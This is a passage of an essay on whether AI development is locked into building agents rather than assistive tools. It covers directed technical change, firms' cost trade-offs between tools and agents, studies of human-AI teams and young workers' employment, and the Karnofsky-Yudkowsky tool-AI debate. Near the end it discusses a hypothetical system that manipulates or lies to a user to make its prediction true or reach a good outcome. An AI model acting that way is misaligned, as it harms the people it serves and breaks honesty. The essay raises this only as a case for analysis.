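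In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described two ways of automating metal-cutting machine tools after the Second World War. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, then repeated them. In numerical control, engineers calculated the movements from drawings and put them on tape, which in principle made the machinist's skill unnecessary. The US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later bought the machines for its contractors. Noble argued that managers and officers favoured numerical control largely because it moved control of the work from the shop floor to the office, and that record-playback was never fairly tested.

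A defender of numerical control can answer that the Air Force needed aircraft parts with curves too complex for any machinist to cut by hand, so there was nothing to record. Record-playback was also worse for workers than it may sound, because one machinist's recording could run on many machines, much as an AI company today can train a system on the work of employees it may later replace. But Noble showed at least that the way a factory automates is a choice, and that the buyer's interests, which may include control as well as output, can influence that choice. Chance plays little part in his account, so if he is right, starting again with the same buyers would probably have led to the same machines.

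Economists study deliberate choices of this kind as directed technical change. Firms do research where they expect the most profit, which depends on prices and market size, and they find it easier to improve what they already know. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu et al., 2012) showed that under these conditions research can stay with a polluting technology merely because it has a head start, and that temporary subsidies can redirect it permanently if clean technology is a close enough substitute. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) found evidence for this mechanism in car industry patents from many countries. Firms that had patented more clean technology in the past went on to patent more of it, and higher fuel prices also pushed firms towards it. No comparable study exists for AI tools and agents.

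### What might hold AI on its present course

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives the most developed account of path dependence in AI. It argues that leading AI firms have become good at building automation software and marketing it to businesses, so their business models lead them to more automation. An incumbent may even see tools that make workers more valuable as a threat to its main source of profit. Start-ups also pursue automation, because they build on the incumbents' platforms and hope to sell their technology to these firms. The problem gets worse if automation is ready for sale while tools that help workers still need years of investment.

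This mechanism is plausible, but the three economists offer no measurements of it in AI, and they call their claim that firms are not adopting pro-worker tools an "informal assessment". The companies' history also fits the account imperfectly. OpenAI reached the mass market with ChatGPT, which launched as an assistant, not an agent, and Google earned most of its revenue from advertising. Both companies then moved towards agents, whereas if existing business models determined the direction, OpenAI should have kept to assistants and Google to search.

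Acemoglu and colleagues also suspect that an ideal influences what firms, researchers and funding agencies pay for. They describe AI researchers as gripped by a vision in which machines that exceed all human capabilities are the highest possible goal. OpenAI's Charter is good evidence that this ideal exists. OpenAI published it in 2018, years before any agent could do much useful work, so the aim came before the proof that agents would sell. However, by the economists' own account, the field has had this ideal since its beginning and produced narrow programs for most of that time, so the ideal alone cannot explain why companies turned to agents in the 2020s.

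It could still have had an effect through expectations. In Arthur's model, a technology can lock in sooner if people believe it will win. An investor who accepts Mechanize's argument that agents are inevitable has a reason to fund agents rather than tools, which agents would soon make obsolete. Acemoglu and colleagues complain that AGI is used this way, as an argument against almost any long-term investment except in AGI itself. If enough investors and engineers reason like this, their belief that agents will win helps make it true.

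Benchmarks may push in the same direction. Many prominent tests measure whether a system can match people at a task without their help. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's GDPval (2025) both work this way. In GDPval, experts compare a model's finished work with a professional's. Erik Brynjolfsson warned in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that a preoccupation with imitating human abilities leads to machines that substitute for workers. These tests are also cheaper to repeat. METR can reuse its human times for every later system, but researchers who test how well people work *with* a system have to pay new participants each time.

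Such tests are possible. Acemoglu and colleagues cite experiments in which some combinations of people and AI did better than either alone, and others did worse. AlphaFold is a good example of a tool that came from a benchmark. Randolph (2026), in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, quotes John Moult, a founder of the blind test in which AlphaFold succeeded, as saying that DeepMind chose protein structure because it offered a clean way to show whether the company had succeeded. The test compares predictions with structures measured in the laboratory, not with human performance. A clear target therefore seems able to attract a leading company to scientific tools, though it is harder to say how many other scientific problems could provide one.

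The mechanism that most resembles Cowan's reactors is investment in training environments, the simulated workplaces that companies such as Mechanize build for sale. The Information reported in September 2025 that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. An environment can train several generations of models, and better agents bring in customers, whose payments buy more environments. This is a real source of increasing returns, but its size is unknown because the companies do not publish comparable figures for their spending on agents and on tools. Some of the investment also improves tools. A model that has learned to repair software in a simulated office is a better assistant to a programmer, even one who never lets it work alone.

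That overlap is a problem for the comparison with Arthur's model, in which progress in A does nothing for B. Acemoglu and colleagues write that pro-worker AI is a different vision of how to use the same technology, not a fundamentally distinct one. If so, a company could turn from agents to assistive tools without giving up its models, its chips or most of its staff, and lock-in should be weak. Lock-in would be stronger for narrow scientific tools, because they need their own data and specialists, and developing office agents produces neither.

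### Hassabis and the race after ChatGPT

Critics of the present direction like to quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a winner of the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. He is usually quoted as saying that if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". He told *The Guardian* this in 2025, but many people heard it in a 2026 interview, *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, in which Cleo Abram read it back to him.

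Hassabis did not withdraw the remark. He explained that he had wanted the best scientists to work together on the last stages of AGI, in an effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and to understand each step before taking the next. This might have taken a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, developers would have built many narrow systems like AlphaFold, so that people got cures, materials or new sources of energy without waiting for AGI.

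Hassabis gave two reasons why it had turned out otherwise. The first was technical. Language proved much easier than he and his colleagues had expected. They had thought they might need up to three more breakthroughs, but an existing type of neural network, the transformer, was enough when combined with some reinforcement learning. The second was an accident of timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as something like a research experiment, and no one, including OpenAI, foresaw how popular it would be. Google had roughly equivalent systems but was too aware of their flaws to see that people would find uses for them. As a result, Hassabis told Abram, everyone is now locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race", with rivalry between the United States and China on top of it.

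Hassabis is a well-placed witness, and the surprise at ChatGPT's success sounds like one of Arthur's small events. But several laboratories had similar systems, so if OpenAI had held back, another company might well have released one within a year or two. His account supports the view that chance decided when the race began and who led it, but it is much weaker evidence that the race itself happened by chance.

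Hassabis does not describe a lasting alternative to AGI either. In his ideal history, the narrow tools come first and the scientists still build AGI, but later and more carefully. The critics who quote him usually want tools to replace the goal of AGI, which he did not propose. He also listed benefits of the actual course: faster progress, public access to systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratory, time for society to get used to them, and testing by millions of users that no company could reproduce in-house. He runs one of the companies in the race, so he has some interest in describing the pressure as beyond any one company's control, though it can't be convenient for him to say that his own preferred plan failed.

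### Google's turn to research agents

Google has since moved away from part of that plan. In *Gemini for Science*, the company's May 2026 announcement of a set of AI systems for researchers, senior Google executives Pushmeet Kohli and Yossi Matias wrote that a new era of discovery "won't come from narrow, specialized models, but general agents". In one of the new systems, several agents generate, debate and evaluate hypotheses in a tournament. Another writes thousands of variations of a computer program and scores them in parallel. A third searches the scientific literature and arranges what it finds in tables.

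In July, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) observed that agents had transformed coding over the past year and that scientific research might be next. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the previous year and that nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company. Kohli told the newspaper that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on grand challenges, with a concrete goal for each project, and that "the strategy has evolved".

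The most striking case is John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, and then went to work on AI for coding, the product for which competition was fiercest. *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic* (Roy, Love and Metz, 2026) reports that he had become a key member of Google's coding effort, where the company was struggling to sell to businesses and its rivals were gaining. In June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic.

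The team may simply have broken up because it had finished its work. Moult told Randolph that he was not surprised, because DeepMind had set itself a well-defined problem and largely solved it. A company spokesperson added that many of the moves were more than a year old, and the public database and prediction server remain available. But Moult also listed open problems, such as how proteins change shape as they work, so Google still had questions for a specialised team to study.

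The change is also less complete than Kohli and Matias's sentence suggests. The Decoder reports that some of the former AlphaFold researchers now work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, and others are at Isomorphic Labs, Google's sister company for drug discovery. Kohli and Matias write that specialised models are already speeding up research, and their new package lets an agent consult more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including AlphaFold's database. They present the agents as help for scientists, who would have more time to choose which problems to work on. Google has turned from narrow systems to more autonomous general ones, but it has not announced that it wants to replace scientists.

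### Were agents simply better?

The rival view is that companies build agents because customers get more from them, and that they would have ended up doing so from almost any starting point. Google is the best evidence for this. It had the most famous scientific tool in the world, an AI chief who preferred to build more such tools, and plenty of money from advertising, yet it still turned to agents. Its competitors started with chatbots and also ended up building agents.

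But Arthur's model predicts the same thing. Google looks a lot like the adopter who prefers B by a margin of *d* and switches once A is far enough ahead. When everyone chooses A, an observer can't tell whether A was better from the start or became better because others had chosen it. The fact that agents are more useful today doesn't settle the matter either, since they have had several years of heavy investment. The two readings differ on how useful tools would be if they had received as much investment.

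Several kinds of evidence could separate them. The most direct would be a record of what each dollar of research on tools and on agents has produced, including failed projects. If tools improved as fast per dollar as agents but attracted far less money, the early lead would explain the difference well. No such record exists. AlphaFold can't substitute for one, because people chose it as an example after it had succeeded, and because it learned from protein structures that biologists had already determined in the laboratory, work whose cost is not in DeepMind's budget.

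Comparing developers who started separately would also help show whether usefulness or history explains the present direction. Usefulness would be the likelier cause if companies with different customers, staff and funding all came to build agents without copying each other, while history would be likelier if they were still building different things after a decade. The leading AI companies are a poor sample because they share staff and ideas. Google's change of direction is some evidence, but its employees were worried about rivals at the time, so the decision was hardly independent.

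A third kind of evidence would come from a government paying generously for scientific tools for, say, five years and then stopping. If companies kept building tools, the early investment would have changed the path, as in the models of clean technology. If they returned to agents as soon as the money ended, they would have been following demand. The study of car patents shows that economists can detect such effects when prices vary between firms and enough years have passed. But the commercial market for capable agents is only a few years old, and no government has tried such a subsidy on a large enough scale for us to learn much from it.

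For now, the evidence supports a modest version of the path-dependence claim. ChatGPT's unexpected success started the race earlier, and the race drew people such as Jumper away from scientific tools, so we probably have fewer of those tools than we would have had otherwise. The stronger claim, that a different start would have led to a lasting world of tools without agents, has almost no direct evidence, and Hassabis's account counts against it. But the case that usefulness explains the present direction is not much better, since it rests mainly on a convergence that both explanations predict.

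Google's change of strategy also suggests that large AI companies can switch quickly when they want to, but switching back to tools may be harder. In Arthur's model, it is easy to join the leading technology but expensive to leave it. A company that gave up agents today would lose coding customers to rivals long before it learned whether tools could have earned as much.

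## Why firms replace workers or assist them

Whether AI companies could earn as much from tools as from agents depends on the firms that buy from them. An insurer, for example, can give its claims staff a tool or hand the claims to an agent. Which is cheaper depends largely on how often the agent makes mistakes and how much those mistakes cost.

### A worked comparison

The following figures are illustrative. A worker costs her employer $100 for each case she handles. A tool that doubles her speed cuts the labour cost to $50 and costs $5 a case itself, so the total is $55. An agent costs only $10 a case, but each of its errors costs the firm $1,000 in refunds, repairs or lost customers. If *e* is the share of cases the agent gets wrong,

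cost of the agent per case = $10 + $1,000 × *e*.

With errors in 5% of cases the agent costs $60, so the firm should buy the tool. With errors in 1% of cases it costs $20 and wins easily. The two options cost the same at 4.5%. A firm could therefore switch from tools to agents because the error rate fell from 5% to 4%, without any change in how its managers regard their staff. (If the worker makes errors too, 4.5 percentage points is the gap between her error rate and the agent's at which the costs are equal.)

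The error rate at which a firm should switch from the tool to the agent depends on how much an error costs. If an error costs $10,000, the agent is cheaper only if its error rate is below 0.45%. If an error costs $100, the threshold rises to 45%. The same agent might therefore replace the people who sort enquiries years before it replaces the people who approve payments. Low wages also protect jobs. If the worker costs $40 a case and the tool reduces this to $25, the agent is cheaper only if its error rate is below 1.5%.

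Firms can also use the agent and have a person check its work. Suppose checking costs $30 per case and catches four errors out of five. Each case then costs $40 + $200 × *e*, which at 5% errors comes to $50, less than either the tool or the agent alone. With these numbers, the cheapest option is the tool when the agent's error rate is above 7.5%, a checked agent between 7.5% and 3.75%, and an unchecked agent below that. If an hour of work costs $100, the human time per case falls from 60 minutes to 30 with the tool, 18 with a checked agent, and none with an unchecked one.

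Agents are also easier to scale, an advantage Mechanize's founders illustrated with cleaning robots. If a hundred people each handle eight cases a day without the tool, they can handle 1,600 a day between them with it. To handle more, the firm has to hire, while a firm that uses agents can buy more computing. This advantage matters very little if there are no more cases to handle.

Even the tool can eliminate jobs. If the number of cases stays the same, the firm needs only half its staff. To keep everyone, it has to handle twice as many cases. If it passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 45%. Customers might well order twice as many translations at that price, but the number of car accidents doesn't depend on the price of handling them.

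### Five kinds of technology

A tool can lower the demand for labour, so knowing that a person still does the work isn't enough to tell whether AI helps workers. Acemoglu and colleagues instead call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They define expertise as the know-how for a particular task, and it earns good pay only if it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year and guards about $40,000, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn a guard's job in one to three days.

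The economists illustrate the test with three imaginary products for aircraft mechanics. In 2024, the United States had 161,000 of these mechanics, and their median pay was $79,000. The first product, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to give an uncertified person exact instructions. Airlines would have no reason to keep paying for certified skills, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them.

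The second, the AMT Assistant, works with a trained mechanic. It suggests tests and repairs, completes the paperwork, and generates practice cases. Mechanics can use it to solve rarer and harder problems, but it also lets novices do work that airlines used to reserve for senior mechanics. The third, AMT Liftoff, teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that job yet, so the mechanics it trains don't compete with existing workers.

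Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies in general into five categories.

| Technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a manual one | Rises or falls | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Rises or falls | Little change |
| Automating | Robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls |
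| Expertise-levelling | Clip-on blood-oxygen sensor that replaces a laboratory test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for specialists | Rises or falls |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises | Rises |

The Automator is an automating technology and Liftoff a task-creating one, while the Assistant combines several categories. The two augmenting categories have an uncertain effect on workers because, as in the worked comparison, the price of the work may fall faster than output rises. Automation shifts tasks from people to machines, though it can raise wages elsewhere in the economy by making things cheaper. Only task-creating technology adds work that requires new expertise without taking work from someone else, so the three economists consider it the only category that is unambiguously good for workers.

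As historical evidence, they note that labour's share of American income rose between 1900 and 1980 even though firms automated a great deal, and they credit this mainly to new tasks. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had an occupational specialty that did not exist in 1940. But the new work did not always go to the people whose jobs had been automated. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial. New tasks may therefore help workers as a group while leaving some displaced workers without jobs.

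The categories are difficult to apply to real products. One of the economists' examples, an assistant for electricians and engineers at Schneider Electric, reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on wages. Another gives cleaners step-by-step guidance. The economists think its technology probably differs little from that of Amazon Flex, the app Amazon uses to direct and monitor its delivery drivers. They approve of the cleaners' assistant and disapprove of Flex because of what each employer intends, and admit that they can't predict which model will win.

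### Why firms might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms have reasons to automate even when it is bad for the economy as a whole, though they don't object to automation itself. They point to the incentives of the firms that buy AI, as well as AI suppliers' business models and the ideal of AGI.

Firms can profit from replacing workers even when the economy loses, mainly when those workers earn more than they could elsewhere, a surplus that economists call a rent. Suppose a worker costs $100 a case but could produce only $70 worth of output in her next best job. An agent that costs $80, including its errors, saves the firm $20. The economy loses $10, because it spends $80 on the agent and gains only $70 from the worker's new job. The firm automates anyway because its owners gain $20 of the $30 that the worker loses. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do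 target tasks where workers earn rents. They add that managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it.

A firm can also train AI on recordings of its own employees' best work. Few people would willingly train their own replacement, but employees usually have no right to refuse this use of their work or to charge for it. The firm gets an important input to automation for free, which makes automation look cheaper than it is.

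Johnson, one of the three economists, told MIT Sloan that replacing people is "the path of least resistance that does not require much management imagination". A manager can calculate in advance how much a smaller payroll will save, but has to guess what employees might do with new abilities.

Tax may encourage automation too. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the US taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 5% after the 2017 tax reform, partly because firms could deduct the full cost of equipment at once. That allowance began to shrink in 2023, but Congress restored it in 2025.

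The gap is large, but it may have only a modest effect on the choice between tools and agents. If tax adds $10 to the cost of the worker in the example, a case handled with the tool costs $60 instead of $55, and the firm switches to the agent at an error rate of 5% instead of 4.5%. Tax would change the choice only for firms already close to switching. The effect would be greater where people do most of the work unaided, since a good tool reduces the taxed labour needed per case.

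### Gans's objections

The economist Joshua Gans was openly annoyed by the proposal to promote pro-worker AI. He sees a paradox in defining a pro-worker technology as one that expands workers' capabilities and makes their expertise more valuable, because expertise is valuable partly when few people have it. If AI teaches everyone a skill, it expands their capabilities but lowers the price of that skill. Gans points out that schools do the same. People who could read earned a premium when few others could, and universal education removed it, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers.

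This is a good objection to using the definition as a measure of public benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate it. They note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" don't always coincide, and they see many benefits in expertise-levelling tools. But if the best tools for the public are often not pro-worker in their sense, a government that subsidised only pro-worker tools would choose the wrong ones.

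Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which category a technology will fall into. He takes the economists' example of an AI tool that suggests how to group pupils and what to teach each group. The economists hope the tool would make teaching more sophisticated and might ultimately lead schools to hire more teachers. Gans observes that it could equally let less skilled people teach, which would make it expertise-levelling. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) supports him with the case of cash machines. People expected the machines to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

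His remaining objection is that the three economists have not identified a market failure. The market for fossil fuels leaves out the cost of pollution, but Gans finds no clear equivalent for AI and sees no obvious connection between the proposed policies and a market failure. This objection is less convincing, because the rent and the unpaid use of employees' expertise both make a firm's costs differ from society's, and the tax gap is a distortion that governments created themselves. But these problems are reasons to equalise taxes or give employees rights over recordings of their work, and not necessarily to subsidise particular products. Acemoglu and colleagues are also more cautious in the abstract of a later version of the paper, where they write that the failures "may lead to underinvestment" in pro-worker AI; the original abstract did not include "may".

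### The Turing Trap

Gans had already taken part in a similar dispute. In *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson argued that people who use AI to do more than they could before remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what they produce. If machines merely imitate workers, the workers lose bargaining power to the machines' owners. The trap is that they may also lose the political influence to change the arrangement.

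Brynjolfsson also thought that imitating humans was an unambitious goal. He imagined that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built machines to do every job of his time, such as herding sheep and making pottery. The Greeks would have had unlimited leisure but still no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things that nobody in ancient Greece could make. But he believed engineers, executives and governments all had stronger incentives to automate work than to augment workers.

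Ajay Agrawal, Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that the distinction between replacing and assisting workers depends on whose job we look at. Satellite navigation automated the skill of London's taxi drivers, who had spent years memorising the city's streets. It assisted everyone else with a car and a licence by letting them do a job they could not have done before. In the same way, AI that automates diagnosis could let nurses do work that only doctors do now. Highly paid experts would lose part of their advantage and many more people would gain, so a developer who set out to automate could still reduce inequality.

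Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of this account of taxis. Ride-hailing apps brought many new drivers into the American trade, while drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. They think existing drivers lost while new drivers and passengers gained. The disagreement is mostly over whether to call this outcome good for workers.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's reply to Brynjolfsson is the better argument when automating a task leaves part of the job for a person. Satellite navigation helped new drivers because the car still needed a driver. A driverless taxi automates the driving as well and leaves no driver to assist, so Brynjolfsson has the better argument about jobs automated from end to end.

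### When people and AI work on the same task

Firms would have a lasting reason to keep workers if people with AI usually did better than AI alone. To test this, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone.

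The effect of combining people with AI depended on which performed better alone, and this matters more for the future than the average. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. One set of experiments with similar designs found both results. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and the researchers suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

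Most of these experiments used AI from before ChatGPT. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the numbers. From 420 papers, they found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This doesn't prove that collaboration has got worse, because the margins of error overlap and the studies are different. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, though a second AI system using another developer's models largely agreed with the first.

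A firm can conclude from these results that giving its staff a tool is usually worthwhile, but that once an AI system is better than they are at a task, letting a person make the final decision may make the result worse. In the worked comparison, the checker caught errors and never introduced any, but a real checker who is less accurate than the agent will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

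However, the experiments may understate the value of people. They can compare people working with AI to AI alone only on tasks that AI can do alone, so they leave out work that needs both. Most of them also don't divide the work sensibly. In the newer analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this. Dividing a task this way is closer to what Licklider had in mind than asking a person to approve a machine's answer.

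### More code than people can review

Software is the best place to see what happens when AI becomes good at one stage of a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The researchers counted the pull requests each developer wrote from January 2024 to April 2026.

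Monthly output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. Not all of this increase was due to AI, so the researchers compared each developer before and after starting to use it, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods produced smaller, statistically uncertain estimates. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

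Review did not keep pace, and each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of all pull requests, down from 39%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, but that is a crude measure of quality. Within a year, people had moved from writing code towards approving it, and AI had begun to take over the approval.

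Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much of the extra code reaches users. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved 180% more batches of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

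The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. If both inputs have equal weight and both start at 1,

output = (½ × AI^−3 + ½ × human^−3)^(−1/3).

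If human effort stays the same, doubling the AI input raises output by 21%, and an infinite AI input raises it by only 26%. Under these conditions, the people who do the remaining work become more valuable, and a firm that dismissed them would gain very little from its agents.

The estimate describes how software firms worked between 2022 and 2026, so it can change. If AI takes over the remaining human work, the limit disappears. Human work at the bottleneck is therefore important, and developers have a good reason to automate it next. At He and colleagues' company, review was the bottleneck, and AI did most of the extra reviewing.

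Researchers are also losing the ability to compare work with and without AI. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. When METR tried again, so many developers refused to work without AI that it found the new results unreliable, although it believes the tools now speed developers up more than before (METR, 2026). A cut in participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also affected who took part.

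### How people divide work with Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its model Claude, classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task and as augmentation if the user and Claude work through it together. In the first report, in early 2025, augmentation led 57% to 43%. By August 2025 automation was slightly ahead, 49% to 47%, and in November augmentation led again, 52% to 45%. These figures show no steady movement towards replacement. But when businesses connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use in August 2025 was automation.

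The shares are percentages of conversations, so they are weak evidence about jobs. A lawyer who delegates ten small tasks a day counts as ten cases of automation and still has a job. In later work on its coding agent, Anthropic reports that success depends on how well people understand the problem, not on whether they trained as programmers. If so, the agent shifts value from knowing how to write code to knowing what the code is for. Anthropic sells these products, so independent confirmation would be useful.

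### Fewer young workers

Payroll data show how employers have responded so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, for firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect, and followed employment up to June 2026.

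They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest, leaving the exposed group 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and there was no similar gap in base pay.

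The decline was mainly in occupations where, based on Anthropic's data, people use AI to substitute for human tasks. In occupations where they use it mainly as a complement, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This supports the distinction between replacement and assistance, but people may use AI differently in occupations that were growing for other reasons.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the first version of the study immediately. But the gap continued to widen long after interest rates peaked, which weakens one of the main rival explanations. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy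 research, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

If AI is the cause, it may replace one group of workers by assisting another. A senior accountant with a good tool can do the routine work that used to justify hiring a junior. She keeps her job and may do it better, and no one is dismissed, but a graduate doesn't get an interview. A study of people who already have the tool would measure only the benefit to them.

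### How long assistance can last

For a single task with a checkable result, assistance looks like a stage before replacement. The experiments on teams suggest that once AI is better at the task, human involvement makes the results worse, and the cost comparison gives firms a reason to replace the person. How soon they do so varies greatly. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A failure that a colleague notices immediately costs much less than $1,000, but firms are still a long way from being able to stop checking work like this.

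Jobs should outlast the individual tasks that AI takes over, because people can move to whatever work it still does badly. American banks employed tellers in large numbers for decades after cash machines arrived, but teller numbers have fallen since the late 2000s as customers moved to online banking. A teller who was 40 when the first machines appeared could reach retirement before the decline began, while one who started in 2005 faced it within a few years.

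The hope that AI will assist workers indefinitely therefore depends on new tasks. In the past, people did the new tasks at first because each machine could do only what its makers had designed it for. A general AI system might learn a new task as quickly as a person, or developers might train it on the first few people who do the task well. We can't judge from history whether this will happen, because no earlier technology had that ability. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that such systems are close, and if they are right, new tasks could keep people employed for a long time.

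Firms assist workers rather than replace them where errors are expensive, where agents are unreliable, or where people contribute something the agents lack. Costs alone give firms no reason to prefer assistance, so they will reconsider as agents improve. The shortage of junior jobs could hasten the move to replacement. If firms train too few beginners now, they will have fewer experts in ten or twenty years. That scarcity might push up pay and persuade employers to train people again, or it might make an agent that replaces experts a much better investment.

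## Whether capable tools must become agents

The hope that firms will go on assisting workers depends on developers being able to keep making tools about as capable as agents. Several AI safety researchers doubt this, arguing that a tool will turn into an agent once it is capable enough, or that people will replace it with one. Their arguments support three different conclusions: people can turn tools into agents, people will prefer to do so, and tools can't achieve the same results as agents. Giving up agents would mean giving up what they could achieve only if the third conclusion is true.

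### Google Maps as a model for AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a non-profit that studied how to make very capable AI safe. One of his objections, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but doesn't try to maximise anything in the world. It scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to accept or reject it.

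Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that run in two steps. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can usually separate calculation from execution, so he thought they could run even an AGI as a tool. It would have no reason to trick its user, because neither of its steps is to bring about the outcome it has scored. He expected such a system to be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent.

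Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that both steps are harder than they sound. The calculation can't score every possible action, because there are too many. Even a route planner needs a search method that finds a good route without checking them all. For harder problems, people first have to invent the method. Computer scientists needed about 30 years of research to produce a program that solves any position of Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, which no unaided person can do. A planner that beat humanity at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own code.

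The display step is difficult because a full explanation may have billions of branches. The system has to select what to tell the user, so its programmers have to specify what makes one explanation better than another. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. If the programmers reward good outcomes instead of true predictions, the system might tell a useful lie. Yudkowsky does not claim that any one of these failures is certain.

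This objection applies to systems that select answers for their effect on the user. Google Maps and AlphaFold don't do this. Chatbots come closer, because developers train them partly on whether people approve of their answers.

Yudkowsky imagined a system that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and pointed out that people couldn't verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. AlphaFold now makes such predictions, and biologists can check one by making the protein and measuring its shape, even though they can't follow every step of the program's calculation. A tool can therefore remain useful beyond the limits of human understanding if people can test its answers safely, but they have no such test for a plan to reorganise a country's economy.

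Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's belief that software naturally makes suggestions rather than acting on its own. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without human approval. Programmers make software consult a person only when the person's advice is worth the delay, and usually it isn't. Events have partly supported both men, since companies first sold language models as chatbots, which are mostly tools, and then built them into agents.

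### Waiting for people

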